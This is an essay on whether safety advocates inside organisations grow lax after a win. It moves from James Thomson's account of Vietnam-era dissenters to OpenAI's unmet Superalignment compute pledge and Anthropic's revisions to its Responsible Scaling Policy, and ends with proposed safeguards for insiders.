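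In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to put a question mark after the title, "in a gesture toward my conscience", and lost. The fight may have made the job bearable, but he doesn't say he would have refused it otherwise. The fight can't have left him entirely at ease either, because he calls the pamphlet his most discouraging assignment in public relations.

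### The effectiveness trap

Thomson also describes an "effectiveness trap". An official's effectiveness is the mixture of training, style and connections that makes other people listen. Officials who object too often may hear that they are losing their effectiveness, so they keep quiet on today's issue to have influence on later ones. They also avoid resigning, because they would give up even a small chance of preventing something bad.

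Here the concession comes before the win. Ruth would give way in October to save her influence for a more important fight next year, and she might do so even if she had won nothing in March. That can be sensible. To check, someone could ask her in October which fight she is saving her influence for, and then see whether she fights it. If she finds each new issue too small to use her influence on, she is probably in the trap.

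The economist Albert Hirschman used Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person might leave. An official dissenter has in effect agreed to stay, and everyone knows in advance what he will say, so they can easily discount it.

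Hirschman accepted that the role soothes the dissenter's conscience, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Ball could have felt wretched after every meeting and still have had no effect on policy. Hirschman also saw that leaving can become harder as policy gets worse, because the more harm a government might do, the easier it is for an official to believe that even slight influence is worth staying for. An insider at an AI company who thinks the technology could be catastrophic has an extreme version of that reason to stay.

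### What Thomson could know

Thomson assisted three senior State Department officials in turn and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave his essay an award. That makes him a good witness to what he felt, what colleagues said to him and who stayed in their jobs.

Thomson could not observe Ball's conscience, and he wrote after the war had gone badly, so he already knew the outcome he was explaining. He also had nobody to compare Ball with, such as an equally senior doubter whom no one invited to speak. He concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

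The essay also gives explanations that have nothing to do with feeling virtuous. Thomson thinks exhaustion was crucial, because tired officials stop imagining alternatives. Some doubters also miscalculated. In late 1964 and early 1965, a few State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending ground troops instead, as something to bargain with at a peace conference. They accepted this terrible compromise because they expected it to bring peace, but by the end of 1965 the United States was both bombing the North and fighting on the ground.

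It is also unclear how much the dissenters could have changed. In *No Good Choices*, Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, explains Johnson's decisions on Vietnam mainly by his passion for his domestic programme. If Bator is right, a more stubborn Ball might have made little difference. Bator had no direct role in Vietnam policy, but he knew Johnson well, and his account shows how much two insiders can differ about the same decisions.

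### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the company had never delivered the computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

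OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. That is a reason for the reorganisation, but it doesn't explain the missing computing power. It is arguable whether OpenAI broke the pledge, since it could in theory have delivered most of the 20% in the later years.

The pledge was a safety win for the team, but Leike did not accept less afterward. He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that products had taken priority over safety. The executives may have felt that such a generous announcement entitled them to some leeway, but they would have wanted the computing power for products anyway.

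### Anthropic's changing safety policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safety measures the company would need before moving on to more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

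Anthropic (2026) lists many revisions since then in its public log of changes to the policy. The table shows some of the main ones, with a rough judgement of whether each made the policy stricter.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between rounds of testing instead of three | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for help with developing weapons such as biological and nuclear ones | Stricter |
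| May 2025 | A security standard that no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause, but new public risk reports and safety goals | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

The October 2024 change resembles Ruth's story on a smaller scale. Anthropic finished its latest tests three days late, then doubled the time allowed. It explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The argument is reasonable, but someone who wanted an easier deadline would make it too. The log lists the May 2025 change only as a minor revision to a footnote.

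The change in February 2026 was much larger. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

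GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company did give up a promise about the future, which critics thought was what mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembered Anthropic employees saying that they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting something similar.

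Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, seems to be the current version, but the company has since become stricter in practice. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities during the model's first 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this promise and calls it hopelessly inadequate.

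To support licensing, loosenings would have to be more common after a tightening than at other times. Five revisions, one of them mixed, are far too few to show that. A single stricter change followed by a looser one could easily be chance. If each revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, regardless of earlier revisions, a loosening would come straight after about half of all tightenings.

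Even the order of events is uncertain. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. That same month, according to Amodei, it first had its powerful Mythos-class models, which it held back from general release until June. Holding back Mythos could have made the company feel better about weakening the policy, or weakening the policy could have made it keener to show restraint, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

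### Amodei's list of costly decisions

No insider seems to have said in public statements about these changes that an earlier win made them feel entitled to make a later concession. The closest example is an October 2026 argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Mowshowitz reproduces much of it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, including the dropped pause. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but set the company back. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), one was the delay to Mythos, which he thought had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. Others were its support for a California safety law and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. He wrote that the good deeds "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's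 list.

When Amodei weighed Anthropic's good deeds against its bad ones, he was at most asking readers to judge the company more leniently because of its record. This resembles moral credit, but he didn't say that the good deeds made up for the dropped pause. He defended that change as necessary for flexibility, called four of Calvin's other items ordinary business, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of them better. He was also answering a critic eight months after the change, so we can learn from his list how he defends the company's record, but very little about how he felt in February.

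Amodei made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic had made many mistakes but thought its record vindicated its strategy. He still called for limits on the pace of AI development in the same essay, although he may have asked for less than he would have without his pride in that record.

Less senior staff seem far from complacent. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, more than two dozen sources described debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic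 said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If past wins had made everyone comfortable with later compromises, there would be less of this unease. But uneasy people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and Axios did not compare staff who had won safety arguments with staff who hadn't. Anthropic announced its pause six days later and may have been responding to pressure from its staff, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

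### Other reasons a concession might follow a win

Licensing is one of several explanations that predict a concession after a win. The others don't require anyone's conscience to change, and each, if true, should produce evidence that licensing would not.

The concession may be part of a fair bargain. GovAI describes Anthropic's new risk reports and safety goals as compensation for the promises the company dropped. If Ruth agreed in March to be flexible later, an email or a colleague's memory should confirm it, and her concession should roughly match what she promised. We would also expect her to feel free to refuse if her manager broke his side of the deal. Moral credit, by contrast, doesn't depend on what he does, so she could still use it.

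Anthropic says it dropped the pause because of competition. If competition is the main cause, concessions should cluster around rivals' launches, and teams that have just won a safety argument should give way no more often than other teams under the same pressure. If licensing contributes, the teams that just won should give way more often, even in the same week. Competition can't fully explain Anthropic's behavior, because the company paused its releases in November while it still had rivals. But by then Amodei was also proposing legislation, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint if it bound the other companies too.

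People may also accept a later compromise because they have learned something. When Anthropic (2026) announced its rewritten policy, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. In Ruth's case, the March tests may have shown that one of them was useless. An outside expert who saw the same results would then agree with her decision in October. If she were more lenient than the expert, the reason could be licensing or pressure from her manager. Asking a colleague who faced the same pressure but hadn't won anything would help distinguish the two. New information should also make people stricter when the news is bad, whereas licensing only makes them laxer.

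A series of small steps can take people somewhere they would never have gone in a single step. Thomson writes that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, which grows with each related decision because changing course would mean disowning all the earlier ones. Ruth might drop one test in October, another in December and a third in February. If small steps are the cause, a colleague who spent March on routine work should drop just as many tests. Both should also have been shocked if someone had asked them in October to drop all three at once. This explanation might fit the footnote of May 2025, but it fits February 2026 poorly, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its best-known promise.

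Colleagues' tolerance might matter too. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people who are competent and loyal to a group's norms earn "idiosyncrasy credits", which lead other members to tolerate more unusual behaviour from them. These credits depend on what others think of Ruth, not on whether she feels virtuous.

Ruth may be able to count on her friends' tolerance in October, or she may have used up her manager's in March. If the explanation is her manager's tolerance, someone with ten years of loyal service should be able to win in March and still refuse in October, while a newcomer could not. A private feeling of having earned some leeway should not depend on length of service in this way.

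Several of these causes could operate at once, and a company could look for most of them in its own records of who approved which release and when. It could also compare staff who narrowly won a safety argument with staff who narrowly lost one, since luck would decide many close cases. This comparison too would need a neutral group, because losing might make staff stricter afterward.

### Safeguards

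Most safeguards suggested for insiders don't depend on licensing being real. One is to write limits down in advance. In March, Ruth could have put in writing that no model would ship without a certain test unless someone outside the launch team agreed to drop it. That would help if she later felt entitled to relax, was tired or under pressure, or was gradually lowering her standards. The rule should say who can waive the test, because otherwise it would be a nuisance if the test turned out to be useless.

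Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted about 29 months, so a written limit can fail when the people who wrote it are free to change it. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than being tied "to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, which worked because he couldn't untie himself. But a written limit is useful even when it fails, because outsiders can compare the old wording with the new. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build a better internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards by January 2027, and the company reported success in October 2026.

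Outside reviewers have won no internal disputes and usually have no launch to protect, so they would be useful under almost every explanation above. They would help least when a compromise is part of a fair bargain, since they might object to it without knowing what the company had given in return. Anthropic has also begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. They can see more than visiting reviewers, but they may also become insiders, as Ball did. Thomson's essay ends with a story about Henry Stimson, a former Secretary of War, who supposedly said that the way to bring peace was to bring in a few able people who believed in it, work them until they stopped believing, and then replace them. Rotating the evaluators would be a gentler way to apply this idea.

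Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. Those who sign would promise not to work on making models more capable. They would start a project, including one that others describe as safety work, only after judging that it does more good than harm. They would acknowledge that other work might bring promotion or more respect from colleagues, and commit to resisting those incentives. Gao later added that signers would stay in touch with people outside the leading companies whose views on safety they respect, and let those people criticise their plans. He says he has followed roughly these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI.

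The pledge has obvious weaknesses. People who want to do a project can usually persuade themselves that it does more good than harm, and signing might make this easier by giving them a moral credential. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so it can be hard to tell what counts as capabilities work. Some other people in the discussion thought staff should simply quit, while others thought refusing all capabilities work would rule out a lot of valuable safety research.

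Ruth's promise to keep talking to outsiders seems the most valuable part. Someone who doesn't share her office, salary or launch date may notice that her standards have changed, whatever the cause. Keeping the promise takes a few conversations, though her friends can only judge what she is allowed to tell them.

Some people in the same discussion suggested that staff could make up for the harm their work does by donating part of their pay to safety causes. The person who raised the idea named moral licensing as one of its risks, which is unusual in debates about AI companies. Another objection, which holds even if moral licensing is false, is that people who donate to causes they care about have a reason to keep earning a high salary, and so to keep pleasing their employer. One participant therefore suggested giving almost everything above about $100,000 a year to a charity chosen at random,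 so that money would no longer be a reason to stay.

A few possible safeguards would make sense only if licensing were real and fairly strong. For example, a company could bar anyone with a recent safety win from approving the next release. But if such wins make people more committed to safety, the rule would exclude the strictest people when they were most likely to object.
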